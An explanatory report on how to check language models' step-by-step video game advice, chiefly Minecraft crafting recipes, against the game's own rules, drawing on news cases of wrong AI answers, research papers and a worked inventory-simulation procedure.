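# Checking Language Models' Game Instructions Against the Actual Rules

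## What wrong game instructions look like and why they can be checked

Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, answer many questions about video games, such as how to make an item, how to beat an enemy, or which button does what. They often answer with step-by-step instructions, some of which are wrong. Wrong instructions may list an ingredient that the recipe does not use, leave out a necessary tool, or refer to an object that the game does not contain, and they sound as confident as correct ones. These errors are usually easier to expose than false statements about the wider world, because developers have written the game's rules in code and anyone with a copy of the game can try the step. Researchers have used this advantage, mostly in the building game Minecraft, to study how often models get procedures wrong, why, and what corrects them.

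### Cases from search and gaming assistants

In Trash Goblin, a small game from the British studio Spilt Milk, the player chips debris off buried trinkets, cleans them and sells them in a shop. Chipping cannot harm a trinket. In 2025 the journalist Stephen Totilo, who writes the newsletter Game File, asked Google whether it could. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, returned a yes and a warning to take care with debris attached directly to the trinket, since a hit there could break it. Al-Sibai quotes the answer and the warning in *Google's AI Is Committing a Unique Evil*. The warning adds a wrong instruction to the false claim, and a player who believes it will work slowly and carefully for no reason.

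According to Engadget's *Hitman on iOS, martial arts survival and other new indie games*, staff at the studio, Spilt Milk, also got incorrect answers when they tested the feature. Some answers were right but cited the wrong source, and some of the information was about a different game.

Microsoft built an assistant, Gaming Copilot, for this kind of question. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Thinks Gamers Don’t Actually Want to Play Their Games* describes a trial on a handheld console. The reviewer asked how to swap or put away weapons in the adventure game Indiana Jones and the Great Circle, and the answer was to press a bumper, one of the buttons on the controller's shoulder, and use an "item wheel". The game actually puts weapon-swapping on the d-pad, the cross-shaped control under the left thumb. For leaning around corners, the answer was to nudge the thumbstick, but the player has to click left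 or right. An answer about Hades II was correct but incomplete. The reviewer wanted Kudos, a resource that pays for decorating the player's camp, and the assistant's advice was to complete more runs. It left out that players can also get Kudos by selling spare items to a character called the Wretched Broker.

In a stranger case from July 2026, fans waiting for news of The Duskbloods, a game that the studio FromSoftware had not yet released, had been amusing themselves on Reddit by inventing bosses (the powerful enemies that end a stage) and writing guides to beating them. Walker (2026), in *Desperate For Duskbloods News?*, asked Google which bosses were hardest and got three names, with an explanation of why each was difficult. FromSoftware had not announced any bosses, and the answer's only source was the Reddit forum. When Walker then wrote that he was stuck on the second stage of one of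 these fights, Google gave him a list of tactics, including retreating to the arena's narrow entry stairs.

Microsoft put a test version of its gaming assistant into the Xbox mobile app in May 2025, and Xbox's *Your Personal Gaming Sidekick Awaits* (2025) announced the start of its rollout on Windows PCs that September. On 5 May 2026 the new head of Xbox, Asha Sharma, said that the company would wind down the assistant on mobile and stop developing it for consoles. She explained in a post, reproduced in Engadget's *Xbox is ditching Microsoft's Copilot AI* (2026), that Xbox would retire features that did not fit its direction, and she did not mention accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma kills Copilot for Gaming* notes that she did not address the PC and handheld versions.

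Google has taken the opposite approach with Play Games Sidekick, a panel that opens over an Android game and offers AI-based tips. Two weeks after Sharma's post, Android Authority's *Google is bringing Android's gaming Sidekick to more users* (2026) reported that Sidekick would soon expand worldwide. When Google announced Sidekick, it presented a conversation with Gemini as the alternative to leaving the game to look for a walkthrough.

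A player who asks for help usually does not know the answer, so they are unlikely to notice a wrong one. Creative Bloq's *Google AI Overview gets Pokémon facts wrong, gamers are infuriated* quotes a Reddit user who thought Google's summaries were decent when asking about unfamiliar topics, but lost confidence in them after the first question about Pokémon, a subject they knew.

### Where the answers come from

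A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training has adjusted so that the model predicts a huge body of writing well. Much of that writing is about games, so the weights store a good deal of game lore in some form. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, including the steps, their order, and the materials and tools. A model's parametric knowledge can include procedural knowledge as well as facts such as capital cities and dates.

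This process doesn't guarantee that the most likely continuation is true. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when a model presents it as fact but it is false or unsupported by any information available to the model.

Many products use retrieval, in which the system first fetches passages from a source such as a web search or a game wiki and gives them to the model along with the question. A Microsoft representative told GeekWire that the gaming assistant draws on Bing's index and results, and that players should check its answers against other trusted sources. Retrieval can supply a fact missing from the model's weights, but it can also introduce errors. The fault in the Duskbloods answers came from a joke that the search returned.

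In an agent, the language model chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. A chatbot can only tell a player to mine iron, but a Minecraft agent has to get the iron. It typically relies on a controller, which turns an instruction such as "mine iron" into movements and clicks. If the model has a recipe wrong, a chatbot's user loses a few minutes, but an agent can spend its whole run attempting something the game will never allow.

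### How crafting works in Minecraft

Xbox's product page *Gaming Copilot (Beta)* includes a sample question about the materials for a sword in Minecraft. A sword takes one stick and two units of a single material, such as planks, cobblestone, iron ingots or diamonds. The player must stack the three pieces in a column, but the grid that every player carries has only two rows. The sword therefore also needs a crafting table, a block with a three-by-three grid, which is not a material and is not used up. An iron sword takes many more steps because the player must first obtain the ingots.

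Minecraft's world consists of blocks, and the player starts with nothing. The player progresses by gathering blocks, crafting them into other items on a grid, and smelting some of them in a furnace, which burns fuel. A recipe specifies which items the game consumes to make another item, and how many of each. A prerequisite is anything else that must be in place, such as a tool, a workstation, or fuel. A tool's level determines what the player can collect with it. A wooden pickaxe can collect stone, but breaking iron ore with it destroys the block and yields nothing. Iron requires a stone pickaxe, and diamond requires an iron one.

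The shortest ordinary route from bare hands to an iron pickaxe runs as follows.

| Step | Uses up | Must be in place | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a tree trunk | nothing | nothing | logs |
| Craft planks | 1 log | nothing | 4 planks |
| Craft sticks | 2 planks | nothing | 4 sticks |
| Craft a crafting table | 4 planks | nothing | 1 crafting table |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table | 1 wooden pickaxe |
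| Mine stone | nothing | wooden pickaxe | cobblestone |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table | 1 stone pickaxe |
| Craft a furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table | 1 furnace |
| Mine iron ore | nothing | stone pickaxe | raw iron |
| Smelt | 1 raw iron, some fuel | furnace | 1 iron ingot |
| Craft an iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table | 1 iron pickaxe |

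The quantities add up across steps. Three pickaxes take six sticks, and sticks come in fours, so the player makes two batches from four planks. The crafting table takes four more planks and the wooden pickaxe three, for a total of eleven, which requires three logs. The player also needs eleven cobblestone, three for the stone pickaxe and eight for the furnace, plus three raw iron and fuel. A dependency graph links each item to the items and quantities needed to make it. The table is one such graph written out in lines, and an error in a basic item affects everything that depends on it.

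### Kinds of error

Wrong instructions go wrong in a handful of recurring ways, and the iron pickaxe supplies an example of most of them.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong ingredient | An iron pickaxe from three raw iron, instead of ingots, and two sticks |
| Wrong quantity | A furnace from nine cobblestone; the game takes eight and leaves the middle of the grid empty |
| Missing prerequisite | "Mine iron ore", to a player who has only a wooden pickaxe |
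| Wrong action or control | The bumper for swapping weapons in Indiana Jones, where the game uses the d-pad |
| Wrong order | "Craft a furnace, then mine the cobblestone for it" |
| Invented item | A steel ingot, which Minecraft does not have |
| True but incomplete | More runs as the way to get Kudos in Hades II, with no word of the Wretched Broker |

"Item" here broadly means any object, creature or effect that the game does not contain, including the Duskbloods bosses and the breakable trinket.

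These categories overlap somewhat. Raw iron in the pickaxe recipe is a wrong ingredient, but it could equally count as a skipped smelting step. A missing prerequisite and a wrong order can also look alike, since in both cases the player reaches a step without what it needs. It is a wrong order only if the text mentions the needed thing later. True but incomplete instructions differ from the rest because a player who follows them still gets the result, but doesn't learn of another way that might suit them better. Some instructions that fail are correct for a different version of the same game.

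### Why a game can settle the question

Al-Sibai's article mentions another false claim from AI Overviews, that the musician MJ Lenderman had won 14 Grammy awards. To refute it, someone has to consult a record of the awards and trust that record. Minecraft's code determines how crafting works, so checking a recipe against it doesn't require trusting a separate record. If the game turns eight cobblestones into a furnace, that is the recipe, even if a wiki, a forum or a model's answer gives a different one. The rules a game applies, in a stated version and edition, are the ground truth for instructions about it.

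The rules are also finite, so a researcher can list every recipe and ask a model about all of them. Because the game executes its rules, a tester can put the items into the crafting grid and see whether a furnace comes out. The tester can repeat this thousands of times without paying an expert or putting a patient or customer at risk.

Outside games, evaluators often can check only whether a cited page supports a claim, which is a weaker test than checking whether the claim is true. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis of AI Overviews that used this test and found that one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. But an unsupported claim can still be correct, and Google's answer about the Duskbloods bosses was wrong even though it had a source, a forum full of people making things up. With a released game,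 a checker can test the claim against the game itself.

Not everything a player might ask can be checked this way. One of Microsoft's demonstrations for GeekWire was a request for tips on which character to play in the team shooter Overwatch 2. The game's code sets how much damage each character does, but not which one a particular person should pick. Gizmodo's reviewer also got advice to lower the screen resolution in Indiana Jones to 720p, although the device already managed about 40 frames a second at 1080p. The reviewer called this bad advice, and most owners of a $1,000 handheld would probably agree, but it is a judgement about how to trade sharpness for smoothness, and no rule of the game contradicts it.

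Even hard facts differ in how much work they take to check. One attempt disproves the nine-cobblestone furnace recipe. Repeated attempts can't prove that a trinket never breaks, because the next attempt might break it, so someone has to read the code or ask the people who wrote it. Checking the Kudos answer requires a complete list of the ways to get Kudos, since trying the suggested way only confirms that it works.

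### False knowledge and failure to follow a rule

If a model answering from memory says that a furnace takes nine cobblestones, it has made a false statement about the game. If it still says nine after the user pastes the correct recipe into the prompt, it has failed to use information it was given. Researchers have used the phrase "procedural hallucination" for different failures of this second kind, so the phrase doesn't reliably indicate whether a paper is about knowledge of procedures.

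*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedural hallucination as a model's failure to follow a rule in the prompt that determines one checkable answer. The test prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later sets KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, then asks for KEY1. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, got none of 400 trials right. When the researchers repeated the correct KEY1 assignment close to the question, it got 399 right.

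Karim and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity on trials where it had picked the wrong word. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, recovered the right word 74% of the time in one setting, against about 2% by chance. So the information was in the model's final layer but didn't reach the output. The tasks were artificial and the models small, and the researchers do not claim that the same mechanism explains every failure on long documents.

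Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) use the same two words in *DIALFORK* for a conversation that departs from its prescribed steps. Their agents are instructed to take a user through fixed steps, such as asking which apartment the user wants to see before booking a viewing. The agent may follow the wrong set of steps, skip or repeat some, pursue a different goal, or keep giving way to a competing demand such as confirming every detail. They generated 2,134 conversations that kept to the steps, then re-ran each one 16 times with a bad instruction inserted partway through, which gave 36,278 conversations in all. Their central point is that a conversation can be wrong as a whole even if no single sentence in it is false. This holds for an agent that asks for the user's name twice, but less well for another of their examples, in which the agent announces that a viewing is booked before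 the user has chosen an apartment.

A Minecraft assistant that is told to ask which edition a player has, but gives a furnace recipe without asking, has hallucinated procedurally in the sense used by Burdisso and colleagues, even if the recipe is correct. The distinction between procedural and factual errors also affects the remedy. Giving a model the right wiki page can fill a gap in its knowledge, but Karim and colleagues argue that retrieval is not enough by itself when the evidence is already in the prompt and the model fails to use it.

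## Choosing the version and the source of the correct rules

An instruction is right or wrong only for a particular game, edition and version, with particular modifications installed. For example, Minecraft players had to find saddles and could not craft them until June 2025, when the game's studio, Mojang, released an update. Mojang's patch notes, *Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.6 Chase the Skies*, list saddles as craftable, and according to the gaming site Sportskeeda, they never had been before. For years, players had correctly written in guides and forum posts that saddles could not be crafted, and language models learned from text like that.

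One update can also change several instructions at once. Mojang's *Minecraft Java Edition 26.1* describes a 2026 release that lets players make a name tag from one sheet of paper and one metal nugget. The same release removed name tags from the chests in woodland mansions and ancient cities, so advice to search a mansion for one is now out of date.

Minecraft has two editions, with separate code and different version numbering. Java Edition runs on PCs, while Bedrock Edition also runs on consoles and phones. Sportskeeda's *Minecraft Bedrock 1.21.90.21 beta and preview patch notes* covers the test build that brought the new lead recipe to Bedrock. Recipes can also differ between editions. Microsoft's *Recipe Documentation*, which describes the Bedrock format, gives an example recipe for a boat that uses five acacia planks and a wooden shovel, while Java Edition requires only the planks.

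Players can also change the rules. A data pack is a set of small files that can add recipes to Java Edition or replace the original ones. Minecraft Forge's *Recipes*, part of the documentation for a popular modding tool, notes that a new recipe needs only a data pack, not new code. On a server with such a pack, a furnace could take nine cobblestones instead of the usual eight.

### The Tea that Pokémon Blue does not have

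In March 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began livestreaming an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. In that game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him fresh water, soda pop or lemonade bought from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants a special item called Tea instead, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. The agent still tried to get Tea at several points, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

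"Bring the guard Tea" is a correct instruction for FireRed. The model probably learned it from guides to the remakes, which describe the same towns and guard as guides to the original.

The error was hard to correct because Zhang's software kept the model's goals and summaries of past play in its prompt, so the model read a false goal again on every turn. Developers call this context poisoning. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns and was supposed to point out hallucinations, but it caused some of the agent's fixations.

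For a second run, which began in May, Gemini was prompted to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard anything it knew about the game's events, where items are, and where Pokémon appear. This seems to have worked at least in part, since several hallucinations from other Pokémon games did not recur. But much of what Gemini knew about Pokémon Blue was correct, and being told to ignore it may have hindered the agent in a few critical places.

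The first run took 813 hours and the second took 406.5. Zhang modified the software throughout the first run and used a newer version of the model for the second, so the difference does not measure the effect of the prompt.

### Where a checker can find the rules

For Minecraft recipes, the best starting point is the data that ships with the game. *Recipe*, a Minecraft Wiki page in a copy from November 2025, documents the Java format. Each ordinary recipe has its own file in the data/minecraft/recipe folder of the game's program archive. The cake file contains a pattern of three rows, AAA, BEB and CCC, and a key in which A means a milk bucket, B sugar, E any egg and C wheat. Counting the letters gives three milk buckets, two sugar, one egg and three wheat. Another field names the result and its quantity, which defaults to one.

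Bedrock recipe files look similar to Java's. In the iron pickaxe file that Microsoft reproduces, the top row is XXX, and each of the two rows below has a single # in the middle. X stands for an iron ingot and # for a stick, so the recipe takes three ingots and two sticks. The file also specifies that the pickaxe is made at a crafting table. Java's format has no field for this, so a checker has to infer that the recipe needs a table because the pattern is too big for the two-by-two grid in every player's inventory.

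These files omit a lot of what a player needs to know. A smelting file gives the ingredient, cooking time, experience points and result, but not the fuel. The game's built-in code handles dyeing armour, repairing tools and copying maps, while anvils, looms and Java's brewing stand use other systems. Mojang's *Recipes* does list potion brewing among Bedrock's recipe types. No recipe file records which pickaxe can collect which ore, so a checker with only these files would catch a wrong pickaxe recipe but miss incorrect advice to mine iron with a wooden pickaxe.

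The game files for a given version don't go out of date for that version, but a program written to read them may fail on a later one. *How Minecraft Stores Crafting Recipes* describes a group project that needed every recipe and took them from the game files, because copying them by hand or scraping the wiki looked impractical. In version 1.18.1 the folder was called "recipes". It is now "recipe", so a script written for the old name finds no recipes in a current copy of the game.

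Testers can check anything the files leave out by running the game, as long as someone can set up the situation. Mojang's *Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.5* describes a framework for automated tests inside the game, in which the tester sets how many times to attempt something and how many attempts must succeed, which helps when outcomes depend on chance. Game settings can still mislead the tester. For example, when the game rule doLimitedCrafting is on, players can use only recipes they have already discovered, so a correct furnace recipe may fail.

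Official patch notes show what changed and when, but they can be vague. The notes for Minecraft 1.21.6 list an updated lead recipe without giving it, so a reader has to learn from Sportskeeda or the game files that string replaced the slime ball. Notes on test builds can also be out of date by release. Mojang changed the recipe for the dried ghast block from bone blocks to soul sand during testing, so a guide based on an earlier build has the wrong ingredient.

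A community wiki covers far more than recipes, including where to find things and how to use them. But it can be out of date, because volunteers have to notice each change and old copies stay online. A copy of the Minecraft Wiki on the hosting site Fandom still describes an upgraded item as keeping its "NBT tags", an older way of attaching data such as enchantments. The newer copy of the page has "components" instead. The difference doesn't matter to most players, but someone writing software from the older page would get the format wrong.

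A printed rulebook is the main source for board and card games, where the players themselves apply the text. For a video game, a manual can't include changes developers made after it was printed.

| Source | What it covers | How it goes out of date | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe files | Ingredients, quantities and layout | A new release brings new files | Omits fuel and tool levels; a data pack may override it |
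| Running game | Anything a tester can set up | An automatic update changes the version | Settings or chance make a correct step fail |
| Patch notes | Changes in one release | Later releases change the rules again | Vague wording; recipes from test builds |
| Community wiki | Almost everything players ask about | Editors fall behind; old copies stay online | Mistakes; mixed-up editions |
| Printed rulebook | The rules as the publisher wrote them | Corrections and new printings | Gaps and ambiguous wording |

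For a Minecraft recipe, a checker should take the answer from the game's recipe files and confirm doubtful cases in the game. The wiki is more useful for deciding what to ask and for looking up rules that the recipe files don't contain.

### Finding the questions that an update has made stale

A game update may make some of a checker's questions and answers out of date. *ChronoPlay* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the updating of question sets used to test systems that answer players' questions by retrieval. Its software builds each question from official announcements and wiki passages, and phrases it using patterns from real players' posts. It stores the question with its answer, supporting passages, topic, date and a list of the in-game entities involved, such as items, characters and places.

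When the game's developer publishes an update, the software takes these steps:

1. A language model lists the entities in the announcement.
2. The software marks every stored question that shares at least one entity with that list as stale.
3. It removes the stale questions and writes new ones on the same topics.
4. It adds the announcement to the documents that the systems under test can search.

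The second step has a simple formula. If D<sub>t</sub> is the set of questions at time t, σ(d) is the set of entities for question d, and σ<sub>update</sub> is the set of entities in the announcement, then

$$D_{\text{stale}} = \{\, d \in D_t \mid \sigma(d) \cap \sigma_{\text{update}} \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

A question counts as stale if it shares an entity with the update's announcement. For Minecraft's June 2025 update, the announcement's entities would include the lead and the saddle, so the software would replace a question about how to craft a lead.

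This rule can discard correct answers and keep outdated ones. It would also discard a question about which animals a player can put on a lead, even if the answer had not changed, which adds some work but does no harm. Keeping an outdated answer is worse. Suppose an older entry asks what paper is for, and its answer lists books and maps. The 2026 release made paper an ingredient in name tags too. The release notes do mention paper, but if they had said only that players could now craft name tags, the software would have kept the incomplete answer.

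The fourth step adds the new announcement without removing the old documents, so a passage with the slime-ball recipe would stay in the collection, and a system could retrieve it and repeat it accurately. He and colleagues scored answers separately for correctness and for faithfulness, meaning how closely an answer follows the retrieved passages. On questions about crashes in PUBG Mobile, one system scored 0.92 out of 1 for faithfulness and 0.09 for correctness. Retrieval on this topic was very poor, and they think the system was probably summarising documents that were on a similar subject but wrong.

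They applied the method to three games with very different histories.

| Game | Period | Wiki documents | Official updates | Questions | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying Light 2, a zombie action game | January 2022 to July 2025 | 310 | 199 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Dune: Awakening, a newly released survival game | June to August 2025 | 3,377 | 43 | 3,000 | 6 |
| PUBG Mobile, a shooter with regular seasonal events | January 2024 to July 2025 | 142 | 27 | 1,400 | 7 |

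Three experienced players checked 70 entries per game and on average judged 97.3% of the generated answers correct for Dune, 93.2% for PUBG Mobile and 92.3% for Dying Light 2. So a system that scores a few points below perfect on these questions may have made no mistakes.

### Rule changes and changing questions

Scores varied a good deal between phases. One measure was top-three recall, the share of relevant passages that a search system returns in its first three results. For text-embedding-3, the strongest search system in most phases, recall in Dying Light 2 fell from 0.551 in the third phase to 0.419 in the fourth. In PUBG Mobile it ranged from 0.338 to 0.577, while in Dune it stayed between 0.343 and 0.381.

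Updates change a game, and players also change what they ask about. New players want to know whether a game runs on their computer, and later how its systems work. He and colleagues tracked the topics of players' posts and started a new phase whenever the mix of topics changed by more than a small threshold. They then adjusted the test questions to match the new mix.

In the PUBG Mobile test, recall fell from 0.577 to 0.338 between the third and fourth phases, the largest drop in the study, even though the fourth phase had no rule updates. The software had replaced 48.2% of the questions only because players' interests had changed. To separate the effects of rule changes and player interests, He and colleagues built one version of the test that followed only rule changes and another that followed only interests. The rules-only version showed no change in the fourth and seventh phases, which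 had no updates, so it did not reflect the changes seen in the full test, while the interests-only version left out the effects of updates.

Their explanation for Dying Light 2 is less complete. They attribute the drop in the fourth phase to questions about gameplay mechanics, which grew from 17.6% to 31.3% of the total and are harder to find passages for. On F1, a score that combines recall with the share of returned passages that are relevant, mechanics questions got 0.44 and questions about system requirements got 0.73. The overall score fell by 0.12, from 0.519 to 0.396, but the growth in mechanics questions would explain only about 0.04 of that drop even if every additional one had replaced a question about system requirements. The shares of other topics may also have changed, or the questions within each topic may have become harder.

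The correctness scores came from a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and they probably understate how often the systems were right. In a comparison on 150 answers, human experts agreed with nearly 99% of the judge's passes, but the judge passed only 65% of the answers that the experts accepted.

To measure how a game update affects a model's accuracy, an evaluator should ask the same questions before and after the update and change only the answer key.

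### When the rulebook and the code disagree

A checker who relies on written rules assumes that they match the game. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) could test this assumption thoroughly in *GENSTRAT* because they had both the text and the code. Their software generates new two-player card games with betting. Each building block of a game, such as dealing or peeking at a card, has a plain-English description, and the software joins these descriptions into a rulebook. Language models then read the rulebook and play each other, while the game engine, the program that runs the game, enforces the rules.

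Even so, 34 of the 50 rulebooks had defects. In 32 of them, the text left out a detail that the engine decides, such as whether the prize in an auction lets the winner swap a random card. In 12, the written rules have players pay certain hidden costs at the end of the game, but the engine deducts the chips immediately, so the opponent can see the smaller stack.

The researchers and eight language-model auditors found these problems by reading the rulebooks and comparing them with the engine. They found no faults in the engine, but automatic checks later found one that had affected about 1% of matches. One check compared each game with a version that a different model had rebuilt from the rulebook alone. If the two behaved differently, either the rulebook was unclear or there was a mistake somewhere.

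To test this method, Shadarevian and colleagues deliberately changed the engine in ten games. The rebuild caught 66 of the 68 changes that affected play, such as removing a legal move or charging a cost one step late, and flagged none of the harmless ones. On the real 50 games it raised 82 flags, most of which came from mistakes in the rebuilt version. Two revealed new problems with the wording, including a discard pile that the rulebook described as face-up although only the player discarding learns the card. People still had to review each flag. After the corrections, a separate checker tested 2,927 claims in the rulebooks more than 220,000 times without a failure.

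The defects made little difference to the results. When the researchers corrected the text and code of the four games most likely to affect the ranking and reran them, no model moved by more than one place. But this was close to a best case, because the text and code came from the same building blocks. A wiki that volunteers write by watching the game has no such link to the code, so its gaps are likely to be more serious.

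If the text and code disagree, the code determines the correct rule, even if it has a bug. The bug is part of that version's rules, so the correct answer changes when the developer fixes it.

### What to record before testing

A checker should write down the conditions before asking a model anything. Otherwise, the checker may be tempted to settle a disputed answer by choosing whichever version makes it right. For the question "How do I craft a furnace?", the record could look like this.

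| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Game and edition | Minecraft, Java Edition |
| Version | 1.21.6 |
| Modifications | No mods or additional data packs |
| Relevant settings | doLimitedCrafting off |
| Source | Furnace recipe file from the 1.21.6 program archive, with the date of copying |
| Accepted ingredients | Eight blocks of cobblestone, blackstone or cobbled deepslate, in any mixture |
| Accepted workstations | Crafting table, or a crafter (a block that crafts automatically) |

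If the test uses a data pack, the record should include the pack's format version, which Mojang numbers separately from the game. For example, Mojang's *Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.6 Pre-Release 1* lists format version 79 for the test build it describes. The record should also include when each item was added to the game, since a model can't have learned about items newer than its training text.

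Listing the accepted answers takes the most work. Many recipe files allow interchangeable ingredients. The eggs in a cake, for example, may be ordinary, blue or brown, and if the answer key lists only one kind, correct answers will be marked wrong. Some items also have several recipes. A player can get an iron ingot by smelting raw iron in a furnace or a blast furnace, or by combining nine iron nuggets. Bedrock also accepts the mirror image of a pattern unless the recipe file rules it out. If the question is how to get an item, rather than how to craft it, the key also has to include finding it and trading for it.

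Players often don't state their version, so the checker has to choose one in advance, usually the latest release. The checker can then either include that version in the question or also accept an answer that names another version and is correct for it. The checker should also compare any answer that fails with other versions of the game, to see whether it is out of date or invented. For example, a Minecraft answer that makes leads from four pieces of string and a slime ball is out of date, because that recipe worked until June 2025, while an answer that calls for a steel ingot is invented, because no unmodified version has ever had one.

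## Breaking an instruction into claims and testing each one

A sentence of advice often contains several claims. Suppose a model tells a player who wants an iron pickaxe to "mine three iron ore with your wooden pickaxe and turn it into ingots at the crafting table." This implies that a wooden pickaxe can collect iron, that three ore blocks are enough, and that a crafting table makes ingots. The number is right, but the tool and the workstation are wrong. Marking the whole sentence false would lose that detail, so it is better to test each claim separately against the rules for the chosen version of the game.

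### The checking procedure

The checker needs the text of the instruction, the rules, the goal, and a list of what the player has at the start. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into steps with one action each. "Craft sticks and a table" becomes two steps.
2. Turn each step into a record with fields for the action (such as mine, craft or smelt), the inputs and their quantities, the tool, the workstation, and the output and its quantity. If the text gives no value for a field, leave it blank.
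3. Match every item name to the game's own list, and report any name without a match as a possible invented item.
4. Compare each record with the game's data.
5. Run the steps in order on a simulated inventory, which is a running count of what the player has.
6. Report the first step that the player cannot do, and what is lacking.

The test in the fifth step is simple. Let I(u) be the number of units of item u in the inventory. Suppose a step uses up c(u) units of each item, yields y(u) units, and needs a set P of tools and workstations. The player can do the step only if

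$$I(u) \ge c(u) \ \text{ for every item } u, \qquad I(p) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } p \in P$$

Afterwards the player has I(u) − c(u) + y(u) of each item u. The values of c, y and P must come from the game's data. If the simulation took them from the instruction, a plan that makes a furnace from six cobblestone would wrongly pass. A crafting table placed on the ground by the player counts as present.

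Stopping at the first failure shows where the plan breaks but misses any later mistakes. The checker can find those by recording the failure, giving the simulated player the missing item and continuing.

Turning prose into records is the least exact part of the work, because whoever does it can misread a step and then blame the instruction. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* by having the model fill in the records itself. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the start of a Python dictionary (a set of labelled entries) with finished entries for a diamond and a diamond pickaxe, and had it continue for 391 Minecraft items. Each entry listed the recipe with quantities, the tool for collecting the item, and whether the player needs a crafting table or a furnace. Codex wrote a usable entry for every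 item except the brown mushroom block. But a yes-or-no field for the crafting table hints that one may be needed, so a model might do better on the form than in the prose that players read.

Matching names also takes judgement. Codex wrote "plank", "wood" and "oak plank" for the item that the researchers' simulator calls "planks", and "cane" for "reeds". Nottingham and colleagues accepted these because players use the same names. But "wood" can also mean logs, and four logs placed in the grid do not make a crafting table. Names also change between versions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, ran some of their tests in version 1.16.5, where players smelt the iron ore they mine. Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, used version 1.19, where the same ore drops raw iron.

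The records can also contain loops. In Codex's answers, collecting a log required a wooden axe, and a wooden axe required a log, so a player who believed both could never start. Nottingham and colleagues deleted links like this to give their agent a graph it could plan with. A checker should report them instead, because this loop shows that a claim is false. Players can break tree trunks with their bare hands, so collecting a log doesn't require an axe. Other loops are correct, such as crafting nine iron nuggets into an ingot and the ingot back into nuggets.

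### What an iron pickaxe takes

Suppose the player has an empty inventory in Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.6, with no modifications, and wants an iron pickaxe. The checker can derive the materials by working backwards from the goal. If the player needs n(v) units of item v and one crafting yields y(v) units, the number of craftings r(v) and the resulting need for each ingredient u are

$$r(v) = \left\lceil \frac{n(v)}{y(v)} \right\rceil, \qquad n(u) = \sum_{v} r(v)\, q(u,v)$$

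where q(u,v) is the number of units of u that one crafting of v uses up, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For sticks, n is six and y is four, so the player makes two batches. Working back through every item in this way gives 11 planks from three logs, 11 cobblestone and three raw iron.

The checker has to add up the materials needed before rounding. Rounding separately for each pickaxe would give three batches of sticks, 13 planks and four logs, so a correct three-log plan would fail.

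*The Ultimate Minecraft Tool Crafting Guide* confirms the quantities for planks, sticks, the crafting table and the wooden pickaxe, and Gamepur's *How to make a Furnace in Minecraft* confirms the eight blocks for the furnace.

Recipe files do not record which tool can collect which block, but other game data does. According to *Tiers*, a page in a copy of the Minecraft Wiki, every pickaxe has a mining level, and iron ore has a tag, needs_stone_tool, that sets a minimum level of 1. Wooden and golden pickaxes have level 0, and stone ones have level 1. The Minecraft Wiki confirms that any pickaxe can mine stone, which has no minimum level. A copper pickaxe can also collect iron ore from version 1.21.9 onward, so an answer that recommends one is right for those versions but wrong for 1.21.6.

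The last requirement is fuel. A furnace takes 200 ticks (ten seconds) to smelt one item, so three ingots take 600 ticks. *How many items are you smelting?* gives the burning time of coal as 1,600 ticks, enough for eight items. But the player doesn't need coal, because two planks smelt three items and two sticks smelt one, according to *Tutorial:Smelting*, another page in the wiki copy.

Three logs leave the player with one spare plank and two spare sticks. The plank can smelt one ingot, with some heat left over, and the two sticks together can smelt another. The wooden pickaxe can fuel the third, since the player no longer needs it after making the stone one. The player therefore doesn't have to gather extra fuel.

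### Running a faulty plan

The plan below resembles what a model might write. The last column gives the result of each step when the checker supplies anything missing because an earlier step failed.

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect 3 logs | Works |
| 2 | Turn them into 12 planks | Works |
| 3 | Make 8 sticks from 4 planks | Works |
| 4 | Make a crafting table from 4 planks | Works |
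| 5 | At the table, make a wooden pickaxe from 3 planks and 2 sticks | Works |
| 6 | Mine 6 cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe | Works |
| 7 | At the table, make a furnace from 6 cobblestone | Fails: the furnace takes 8 |
| 8 | Mine 3 iron ore with the wooden pickaxe | Fails: the ore breaks and drops nothing |
| 9 | At the table, craft the raw iron into 3 ingots | Fails: this takes a furnace and fuel |
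| 10 | At the table, make an iron pickaxe from 3 ingots and 2 sticks | Works |

A checker that stopped at the first failure would report only the furnace error. After correcting it, the player would lose three ore blocks by mining them with the wooden pickaxe, then find that the table does not make ingots. The player would discover the missing fuel only after moving the raw iron to the furnace.

Matching names finds no errors here because every item exists. The other checks catch different errors. The last row of the next table uses a variation of the plan that gives the correct furnace recipe but still has the player mine only six cobblestone.

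| Error | Recipe files | Mining levels | Inventory run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace from 6 cobblestone | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Iron ore with a wooden pickaxe | Missed | Caught | Caught if the simulator includes mining levels |
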